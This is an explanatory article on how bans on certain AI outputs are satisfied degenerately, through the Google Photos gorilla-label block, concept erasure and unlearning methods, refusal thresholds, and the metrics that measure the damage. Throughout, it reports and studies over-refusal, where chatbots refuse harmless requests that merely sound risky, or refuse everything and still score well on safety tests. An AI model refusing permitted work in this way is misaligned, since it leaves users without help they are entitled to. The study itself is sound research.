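# Degenerate ways to satisfy a prohibition: over-refusal, lost neighbouring concepts and degraded output in language and image models

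## What it means to satisfy a prohibition in a degenerate way

AI developers often want a model never to produce a certain kind of output, such as nude images, a living artist's style or an insulting label. A goal of the form "never produce X" is a prohibition. A model can meet it by losing only X or by losing much more, because a test for X measures only whether X appears. A degenerate solution scores well on that test but destroys permitted abilities that nobody asked to remove. These lost abilities are the collateral damage, which researchers usually measure against the original model, before the prohibition was imposed.

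### The gorilla label in Google Photos

In May 2015, Google released Photos, a well-known example, with software that tagged pictures by their content. Within a couple of months, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, a Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and a Google executive promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The fix that users could see was cruder, as Google stopped the app from applying the label to anything, including gorillas.

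More than two years later, the block was still in place and covered more words. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans still worked.

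*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) appears to be the latest press test of the label, and it used only 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time no baboons or orangutans either. Apple's photo app had nearly the same gap. Both apps could find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. The 2018 and 2023 tests used different pictures, so comparing them alone doesn't prove that the block grew, but a Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. It is unclear whether this is still true in late 2026.

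Blocking a word does not fix the underlying recognition error. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien described searching an iPhone for "dog" and getting, among the dogs, a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. This is only one picture in one library, but it is the same sort of mistake, and nobody had blocked the word "dog". Google Photos may have acquired another over-broad block since. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports one user's complaint that searching their own photos for "cannabis" or "marijuana" returned nothing, while searching for "beer" worked. The user says the drug is legal where they are.

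### Black squares and blanket refusals

A recurring thought experiment in this subject takes the gorilla repair to its limit, with an image model that returns a black square whatever the prompt. The model will never draw a nude, a forged Van Gogh or a cat, so it meets any prohibition perfectly. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out that in image-model research, it would get perfect marks for removal while being useless.

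The counterpart in text is a chatbot that refuses every request. Such a chatbot would score well on some safety measures. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports a "non-harmful rate" that counts every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The benchmark also reports how often a model gives a safe output without refusing, and the same model would score zero on that measure.

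A metric can penalise blanket refusal and still give it a fairly high score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models refuse too much after safety training. It uses the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) with precision (the share of its refusals that were warranted). On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a chatbot that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67.

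EraseDiff, a research technique for removing nudity, comes close to producing the black-square model. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, and it blocked nudity on all 200 test prompts. But the model's average score on the GenEval benchmark fell from 0.459 to 0.016. GenEval uses harmless prompts and checks whether each picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

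### Three forms of damage

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the chatbot declines to discuss killing. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often models with various added defences wrongly refused safe prompts, in full or in part. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest, a set of 200 safe questions written to include alarming words, than on 1,000 ordinary safe questions from real users. Surface wording therefore seems to account for a good part of the problem. Some refusals are harder to spot because the answer looks helpful but holds back the core of what the user wanted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had its human raters count such answers as refusals.

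A model can also lose neighbouring concepts, which are permitted concepts close to the forbidden one in meaning, appearance or wording. For example, erasing "cat" can make a model worse at drawing tigers. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then asked for things that look similar. They checked the results with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP recognised the requested neighbour in 85 percent of the original model's pictures, but in only 64 to 66 percent after erasure with four of the five methods tested. The fifth method, UCE, kept the figure at 83 percent, but it also left the erased concept recognisable in 42 percent of pictures, so it had preserved the neighbours partly by erasing less.

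The damage can also affect output unrelated to X. Komaei Koma and colleagues prompted models that had undergone nudity removal with "a green banana and a brown dog". Several left out one of the objects or put a colour on the wrong one. On other prompts, two of the methods produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. Amara and colleagues found distorted shapes and other visual flaws.

In text, the equivalent is repetitive, muddled or meaningless writing, though gibberish does not always count as damage. The method in *BLADE* (2026) sometimes makes a language model answer questions about the forbidden subject with gibberish, while its answers on permitted subjects stay coherent. The paper argues that obvious nonsense misleads nobody, whereas a fluent wrong answer might. That seems fair for a narrow prohibition, but gibberish becomes collateral damage when it spreads to questions the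 model was supposed to keep answering.

### How the two kinds of model work

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a captioned photograph, adds random static to it, and has a neural network estimate the static from the spoiled picture and the caption. Training adjusts the network to make this error small:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the static the program added, x_t is the picture at noise level t, c is the caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that static. The subscript θ stands for the weights, the hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network does.

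A diffusion model starts a new image from random noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, roughly one list per word. The network uses these numbers to estimate the noise in the image, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. The prompt affects the estimate through cross-attention layers, in which each region of the image draws on the words most relevant to it. After dozens of rounds, a picture remains. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

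Those layers serve every concept, and no part of them is reserved for cats. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute much of the damage to this sharing, because a change aimed at one concept can disrupt how the model attaches "green" to the banana and "brown" to the dog.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better.

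The same process produces refusals. After certain requests, the model gives a high probability to openings such as "I'm sorry", and *UniSAFE* detects refusals by looking for such phrases in the first 20 characters. Because the probabilities add up to 1, training that makes a forbidden continuation less likely must make something else more likely. An objective that only makes the forbidden text less likely does not specify the replacement, which is what the model produces instead.

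### Where a developer can impose a prohibition

A developer can change the training data, the weights of a finished model, the model's refusal behaviour, or a separate program that runs between the model and the user.

Acting on the data means leaving the forbidden material out before training begins. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, treats a model retrained without that material as the ideal that methods requiring less compute try to approximate. But retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and filtering can also satisfy a prohibition in a degenerate way. For example, a filter that removes every photograph with bare skin also removes photographs of swimmers and statues.

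Concept erasure edits the weights of a trained image model so that it no longer draws a given object, style, person or kind of content. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained language model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) traces some of the early work. One approach reversed the usual training, adjusting the weights to make chosen passages less likely. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a language model until it stopped recalling the contents of the Harry Potter books, with little loss on standard benchmarks.

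Most such methods need a forget set, the examples or concepts that the model must stop producing. Many also use a retain set, the examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. The preservation term is the part of the training objective that penalises change on the retain set. The developer chooses the weight of this term, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varied it to trace how forgetting trades off against usefulness.

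The contents of the forget set and the retain set also matter. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that when forget sets were padded with material the language model had never memorised, the padding contributed little to the intended forgetting and caused most of the harm on the retain set. Amara and colleagues ran the erasure method AdvUnlearn with its default retain set, which consists of captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These captions don't necessarily mention the neighbouring concepts most at risk, and AdvUnlearn was among the four methods that lost about 20 percentage points on similar-looking things.

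Refusal training also changes the weights, but it aims to change behaviour. The developer trains the model on many forbidden requests, each paired with a polite refusal, and the model may keep the underlying knowledge. Refusal training and unlearning are not sharply distinct. *SoK* counts training a model to reply "I don't know" as an unlearning method, and the technique in *Unlearning That Lasts* trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set.

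The last option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its prompts or outputs. A safety classifier is a separate program that blocks any prompt or output it classifies as forbidden. *UniSAFE* calls the result a system-level refusal, in which the user sees an error message or nothing at all. It found working safeguards in the commercial models it tested but no functional filters in the open-source ones. Simpler filters apply a fixed rule. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, rule-based checks were the defences most prone to over-refusal. One of these checks rejects prompts whose wording is statistically unusual.

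WIRED described Google's gorilla block as a simple rule of this kind, which banned certain words in searches and tags. The New York Times found a hint that image recognition still worked behind such bans. When its reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo, Lens did not name the animal, but the similar pictures it returned were of other gorillas.

### Damage on purpose

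Some of this damage is deliberate. Google's spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, backed the removal of the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search their photos for gorillas, and that with so many users even a very rare error would reach somebody. Chatbot developers make a similar trade-off when they set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a safeguard blocks on purpose.

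The argument is reasonable, though it is easier to accept for a photo search than for a medical question. It also complicates the definition of a degenerate solution, which depends on what somebody asked for. Google knowingly gave up the ability to search for apes. Apple declined to comment on why its app could not find most primates. The reporters thought Apple had switched the search off, but a user typing "chimpanzee" would see the same empty screen if the cause were a fault that Apple had never repaired.

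## Why training objectives permit degenerate solutions

Google knowingly gave up ape searches, but a model can also lose abilities without its developer intending it, because the training loss may not rise when they disappear.

### The general objective

Most unlearning methods for language models minimise a sum of two terms, which Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, write in essentially this form:

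L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is an average over the forget set, and it falls as the forbidden output becomes less likely. L_retain is the preservation term, weighted by λ. Concept erasure with a retain set has an objective of the same form.

Suppose the developer sets λ to zero, and L_forget is the average probability of the forbidden output, which can't go below 0. A model that has lost only X reaches 0, and so does a model that answers "I don't know" to every prompt, so the objective doesn't favour either one.

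The preservation term rules out the constant answer, as long as the retain set includes prompts that call for different answers. The term is usually either the ordinary prediction loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Both are computed only on the retain set, so two models that behave identically on the forget set and the retain set get the same total loss, however much they differ elsewhere. If no caption in the retain set mentions tigers, a model that lost tigers along with cats can score as well as one that lost only cats.

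Networks generalise, so training on the retain set usually protects similar prompts too, but this protection can be patchy. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model after unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. The model still scored 56.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they put an example from the hazardous subject before each exam question, the score fell to 29.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some of that drop may come from the example distracting the model, but a model unlearned with their own method scored 43.0 percent on the same test, so roughly half of the loss was avoidable.

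### Gradient ascent has no floor

Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses this on the forget set:

L_GA(θ) = average of log p_θ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt and y is the answer that the model should forget. The logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so this loss has no minimum. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the loss by another 2.3, although the model had already mostly stopped giving the answer.

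Training also keeps moving the weights after the model has forgotten an example. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, is the gradient of p divided by p. The 1/p factor gives more and more weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that the gradient of log p stays roughly constant in size in a simple linear classifier, because the gradient of p shrinks about as fast as 1/p grows. Each step on a forgotten example therefore moves the weights about as far as the last one did.

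When training lowers the probability of a forbidden answer, the total probability of the other answers must rise. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which gradient ascent on an already unlikely output concentrates probability on the most likely one. For example, a network might give four possible next words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the last being forbidden. One gradient-ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the raw scores from which the network computes these probabilities, lowers the forbidden word's score by 0.99 and raises every other word's score by that word's own probability. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The forbidden word lost less than 1 percentage point, while two permitted words together lost more than 9. This effect may help explain why language models often repeat themselves after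 gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues saw the full collapse in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 language model. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then made to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Even its score for forgetting rose only briefly and then fell, because that score compares the model with one never trained on the biographies, which still writes normal sentences.

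A preservation term may not protect retained answers. Suppose the network cannot lower the log-probability of a forbidden answer by 1 without also lowering that of a retained answer by c. The total objective then changes by −1 + λc, where λ is the weight of the preservation term. If λc is less than 1, the objective keeps improving while the retained answer becomes less likely. Real networks rarely link two answers this rigidly, but Wang and colleagues found a similar outcome when they combined gradient ascent with a KL preservation term on TOFU. After Llama-2-7B had forgotten 5 percent of the authors in the dataset, its score for knowledge of the others had dropped from 0.83 to 0.03.

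### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. It compares the model's current probability for the forbidden answer, p_θ, with the original model's, p_ref:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β)

The developer chooses β, a positive number. As p_θ approaches zero, the loss approaches zero and goes no lower. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

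W = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. With β set to 1, it drops to about 0.18 once the model gives the answer a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. Examples the model has already unlearned therefore barely change its parameters. As β shrinks towards zero, this effect disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

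The paper proves how much this helps in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, when the forget examples overlap little with one another. Over t steps, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to t, while NPO moves them a distance that grows only like log t. The paper calls this exponentially slower progress towards collapse. The proof doesn't cover language models, but the TOFU experiments support the same conclusion. When the task was to forget 10 percent of TOFU's fictional authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that forgot them convincingly and kept most of the model's usefulness.

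NPO still permits the degenerate solution. A model that outputs "I don't know" for every question gives the forbidden answers a probability of zero, so it reaches the lowest possible NPO loss. But NPO moves the weights less than gradient ascent does, which preserves more of the original model. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.83 to 0.03 with gradient ascent and to 0.17 with NPO. Applying a similar weighting to each token, instead of to the whole answer, raised the score to 0.50.

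### How a forget step damages other examples

The objective leaves open which other abilities will suffer. To a first approximation, that depends on how the gradients of different examples line up.

Let g_f be the gradient of the prediction loss on a forget example, and g_q the gradient on another example, q, which the developer wants to keep. A gradient-ascent step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ + ηg_f. For a small step, the loss on q becomes

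ℓ_q(θ + ηg_f) ≈ ℓ_q(θ) + η⟨g_q, g_f⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the inner product is positive, the step that raises the loss on the forget example also raises the loss on q. If it is zero, the loss on q does not change to first order, and if it is negative, the loss on q falls.

Suppose all the gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01. The loss on the forget example rises by about 0.01. The loss rises by about 0.008 on a neighbouring concept whose gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with g_f, and by about 0.001 on a more distant concept with a cosine of 0.1. The increase is eight times larger for the closer concept, although neither concept is in the forget set.

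One remedy is to remove the shared component from the step, and *GRU* (2025) is one of several methods that adjust the forget gradient to protect retained data. For the close neighbour, the developer would replace g_f with g_f − 0.8g_q. The new step has zero inner product with g_q, so it does not harm the neighbour to first order. But its inner product with g_f is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, down from 1, so only 36 percent of the first-order forgetting remains. Scaling the shorter step back to the original length raises this to 60 percent. For the distant concept, the same correction would remove only 1 percent of the first-order forgetting, even before rescaling.

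In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) work out when this kind of damage is unavoidable. They limit the length of each step, require a minimum amount of forgetting, and ask whether any permitted step avoids raising the loss on the retain set. No such step exists if the cosine between the forget and retain gradients exceeds √(1 − s²), where s is the required forgetting as a share of the most that a step of that length could achieve. Below that limit, at least one does. Requiring 60 percent puts the limit at a cosine of 0.8, in line with the example above. Requiring 90 percent lowers it to about 0.44, so a prohibition that requires more forgetting conflicts with more neighbouring concepts.

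This analysis treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps. In a test on Llama-2-7B, one version of the paper's algorithm was supposed to improve performance on the retain set at every step, but slightly worsened it until the researchers reduced the learning rate. The gradients also change during training. In the paper's image-classifier experiments, the conflict between forgetting and retaining grew over time, so a favourable measurement at the start doesn't guarantee that later steps will be harmless.

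### The forget subspace

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) follows the damage over many steps in models simple enough for exact proofs. Its baseline is a model retrained without the forget set, not the original model, so it counts only damage that retraining would have avoided as collateral forgetting.

The first result concerns gradient ascent on a single deleted example in linear regression, where a list of numbers, called a feature vector, describes each example. The expected extra error on a retained example is proportional, apart from a small correction, to the square of the inner product between its feature vector and the deleted one. If all the vectors have the same length, a retained example whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the deleted one therefore has about 64 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.1. If the error were proportional to the inner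 product itself, the ratio would be 8. The error depends on the square because averaging over random noise nearly cancels the first-order effects and leaves the second-order ones.

When there are many forget examples, their feature vectors define a forget subspace, which contains every vector made by scaling and adding them. Dolgova and Stich study a method that trains a logistic classifier on random labels for the forget set. Apart from a shrinking effect from a standard penalty on large weights, the damage to any other example depends on the part of its feature vector that lies in this subspace.

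They then add training on the entire retain set as a preservation term. With long enough training, and with the weight penalty shrunk towards zero, the model agrees with the retrained one on every example in the retain set, but it can still be wrong on a new example that lies partly in the forget subspace. For example, training on the retained photographs of couches can correct the model's answers on those photographs without correcting its answer on a couch it has never seen.

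These proofs assume fixed features and, for the random-label results, at least as many feature dimensions as training examples. Real networks change their features as they learn, so the paper also reports experiments on small image classifiers. One experiment trained a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, then used gradient ascent to delete half of the couch pictures. Accuracy on all retained pictures was 98.6 percent, against 99.9 percent for a retrained model. On the retained couch pictures alone, it was 66.6 percent, against 99.7 percent. The overall average fell only slightly because the damage was concentrated in one of the 100 classes. *PreUnlearn* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models, where damage decreases with distance from the forget set but does not disappear.

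### Refusal as a threshold

Refusal training involves the same kind of interference. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compare the log-probabilities of refusing a harmless prompt and of answering it helpfully. A training step on harmful prompts widens the gap in favour of refusal if its gradient overlaps more with the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt than with the gradient for answering it. They measured this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless prompts that sound risky. A model can therefore learn to refuse such prompts even if every label in its training data is correct.

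A simple way to describe the finished model is to imagine that it gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a threshold. This is the standard picture in signal detection theory. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and measure the distance d′ between their means in standard deviations. To catch 99 percent of harmful requests, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations below the harmful mean. The share of harmless requests above it is then

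Φ(2.33 − d′)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d′ equal to 3, the model blocks about 25 percent of harmless requests. With 4 it blocks 4.7 percent, and with 5 it blocks 0.4 percent.

Even with the last figure, nearly all refusals can be mistakes, because harmful requests may be rare. If, for illustration, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the model refuses 99 of them.

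| Distance between the means (d′) | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per million requests | Share of all blocks that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | about 250,000 | 99.96% |
| 4 | 4.7% | about 47,000 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | about 3,750 | 97.4% |

For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, d′ would have to be about 6. At a d′ of 4, raising the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 percent stops about one more harmful request per million requests but blocks about 134,000 more harmless ones. A developer who fears a catastrophe may still accept that tradeoff, and a safety margin amounts to deliberately setting the threshold low. If the threshold is below every score, the chatbot refuses everything.

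*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) estimated d′ for 13 language models from their refusals. The values ranged from 0.98 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.88. The estimates for Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude are based on only 28 to 30 prompts each, so their ranking means little. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose questions are written to sound alarming, and ordinary requests should be easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

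All 13 models refused more readily when their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, stressed refusing rather than answering. More specific instructions also increased refusals, but d′ rose only from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most detailed. Telling a model to be careful mainly moves its threshold for refusing, trading one kind of error for the other.

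The normal curves are an idealisation, so the table may overstate or understate how many harmless requests the model blocks. If most harmless requests are about recipes and spreadsheets, their scores may be so far from the threshold that the model blocks far fewer than the table suggests. But suppose 1 percent of harmless requests, perhaps from novelists or toxicologists, have the same scores as harmful ones. A threshold that catches 99 percent of harmful requests will also block 99 percent of these, or about 9,900 per million requests, however easy the rest are to recognise.

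### Changing the trade-off

In both arguments, the damage depends on an overlap that can vary, between gradients in one case and between scores in the other. Wang and colleagues argue that whenever the two gradients differ, there should in principle be a direction that forgets without harming retained knowledge, although every existing objective they tested did some harm. Chen, Niu and colleagues came closer with an algorithm, one version of which improved both forgetting and performance on the retain set on Llama-2-7B, even when that set contained paraphrases of the forget data.

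Using better training targets than random labels can also reduce the damage. Dolgova and Stich trained a small helper network on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted couches and used its predictions as the targets for the deleted ones. Accuracy on the retained couches was then 97.4 percent, close to what retraining achieved.

For refusals, the equivalent would be a score that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound risky. Chen, Hao and colleagues found signs that Llama-2-7B-Chat already holds some of the information needed for this. In plots of its internal activity, the two kinds of request formed distinguishable groups at layer 13, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. Two-dimensional plots can hide or exaggerate separation, so this is only suggestive, but some over-refusal may occur because the model loses this distinction in its later layers.

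## How the damage is measured in images and in text

When damage gathers around the forbidden topic, as it did for the couch pictures, a broad test barely registers it. Suppose a language model scores 60 on a general exam, and 2 percent of the questions lie near the forbidden topic. Before unlearning, the model gets 60 percent of those right, as it does elsewhere. If it then fails every one of them, its score becomes

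0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 0 = 58.8

The model has lost a whole area of knowledge, and its score has fallen by 1.2 points. If the exam is multiple choice with four options, the model still gets 25 percent of the lost questions right by guessing, and its score is 59.3. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 60 is about 1.5 points, so either drop could be mistaken for noise.

This dilution affects any average over general prompts, in images as well as text. Each measure also misses some kinds of damage, depending on what it computes.

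### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program runs a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through Inception-V3, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The program fits a normal distribution to each set and computes how far apart the two are:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

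Here μ_r and μ_g are the average lists of numbers for the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are covariance matrices, which describe how those numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. If a single number described each picture, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

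FID is calculated without the prompts, so a model that draws a convincing dog whenever someone asks for a tiger may still keep a good FID. In *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) used a method called ESD to erase everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8, but when prompts asked for a neighbour of the erased object, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised that neighbour fell from 94.5 to 74.6 percent.

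*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also reports a variant called FID-SD, which compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's instead of with real photographs. An unchanged model scores zero. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the erasure method MACE had a slightly better ordinary FID than another method, AC (13.3 against 13.6), but a worse FID-SD (4.6 against 3.2). MACE also preserved far fewer neighbouring concepts, so the FID-SD ranking matched the ranking on preservation. But FID-SD can't distinguish damage from improvement, and Moon and colleagues computed it on everyday captions, few of which mention any particular neighbouring concept.

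FID also has weaknesses unrelated to erasure. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a recognition network learns to ignore texture and sharpness, because a blurry cat is still a cat, but people notice both. It adds that the network's lists of numbers often don't follow the normal distribution that FID's formula assumes. Inception-V3 also learned its categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In a review of earlier studies, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that FID is sensitive to how closely the generated pictures match ImageNet's mix of categories. A developer can improve FID by matching that mix without making better pictures, according to research cited in *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025). *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) warns that FID can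 also change with the method for shrinking pictures and the software version, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Matching the picture to the prompt

The CLIP score compares a picture with its prompt. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, often rescaled. Because the score is a single number for the whole prompt, a picture of a brown banana and a green dog can score nearly as well as one of the green banana and brown dog described in the prompt.

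Combining FID and CLIP score doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tuned a weighted sum of the two on one set of images. On another set, the sum agreed with human rankings only 30 percent of the time, less often than either measure alone.

A more direct test is classifier accuracy on neighbouring concepts. The researcher asks the edited model for pictures of tigers and counts those in which a recognition program finds a tiger. The program usually accepts a malformed tiger, such as one with five legs, and it sometimes misidentifies pictures. Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to recognise cartoon characters and art styles, and it was right about 83 percent of the time in their checks. Even the original model produced a recognisable version of the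 requested neighbour in only 59 percent of pictures, so an edited model's accuracy is informative only when compared with the original's.

Question-answering scores check a picture against the prompt one detail at a time. In Gecko, the version Amara and colleagues used, one model writes questions about the prompt, such as whether the picture contains a tiger, and a model that can process images answers them. The score is the share of correct answers, and a researcher can see which detail was missing. But a missing tiger makes only one answer wrong, so a picture with the rocks, mountains and sky in place but no tiger can score 75 percent.

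Moon and colleagues score each image only on the objects in its prompt other than the erased one. The original model scored 0.564, lower than four of the seven edited models. They suspect the original does worse because it also has to fit the forbidden object into the picture. An edited model can therefore beat the original on a test of preserved abilities simply because it has fewer objects to draw.

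Human ratings can detect flaws that the other measures miss. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people from their own institution pairs of pictures, one from the original model and one from an edited model. For each pair, the participants chose which picture had better overall quality, which had fewer distortions and which better matched the text. The panel was small, but its preference for the original model agreed with the automatic scores.

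A network trained on human feedback can imitate such judgements at lower cost, scoring each picture for beauty or visible flaws. A beauty score does not depend on whether the picture shows the right thing. The network can also rate only what its training covered, so Amara and colleagues left artistic styles out of this part of their evaluation.

### Accuracy, perplexity and judge scores

For text, the most common check on general ability is MMLU or a similar multiple-choice exam. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, studied models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They treated virology, college biology and computer security as neighbours of that knowledge. These are three of MMLU's 57 subjects, so they have very little weight in the overall average, which can hide damage to them.

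A test's format can also hide damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that multiple-choice tests may overestimate what a model has kept, because they don't require it to write a long answer. Some test programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D without having it write anything, so a chatbot that would refuse the question in conversation can still get full marks.

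Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

PPL = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio divides the value after unlearning by the value before, so a ratio of 1 means no overall change.

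Perplexity results depend heavily on the text used for measurement. Ataee and Triantafillou unlearned hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The perplexity ratio was 1.0 on Wikipedia articles and about 10²⁸ on text from neighbouring subjects. Yet accuracy on the three neighbouring exam subjects fell by only 6.6 percent of its original value. Both results are possible because perplexity rises sharply when the model gives the actual next words almost no probability, but a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right letter is more probable than each of the other three. *PreUnlearn* found a milder case in one model after gradient ascent, where perplexity on passages from the same domain rose 3.5-fold while accuracy on questions about them fell by 3.6 percentage points.

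Researchers often use another language model to judge what a model writes. Ko and colleagues had a judge grade answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. Judges may also refuse to grade. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. These refusals matter particularly for this subject because a researcher who drops the ungraded items may lose the questions closest to the forbidden topic.

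### Counting refusals

The basic measure of over-refusal is the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which requires deciding which answers count as refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common methods: searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", running a classifier trained for the task, and asking a general language model to judge.

Phrase matching can miss a large share of refusals. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers from 32 language models and agreed that 94 were refusals. A list of 31 phrases caught only 53 of these and wrongly flagged 4 other answers, giving a refusal rate of 28.5 percent instead of the true 47 percent. Most of the refusals the list missed used indirect language. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, caught 84 of the 94 and wrongly flagged 2 other answers, giving an estimated rate of 43 percent.

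The error is smaller on some other prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on answers to XSTest, phrase matching agreed with the human consensus 90.0 percent of the time and the WildGuard classifier 96.3 percent. The human labellers' disagreements were over partial answers, which neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

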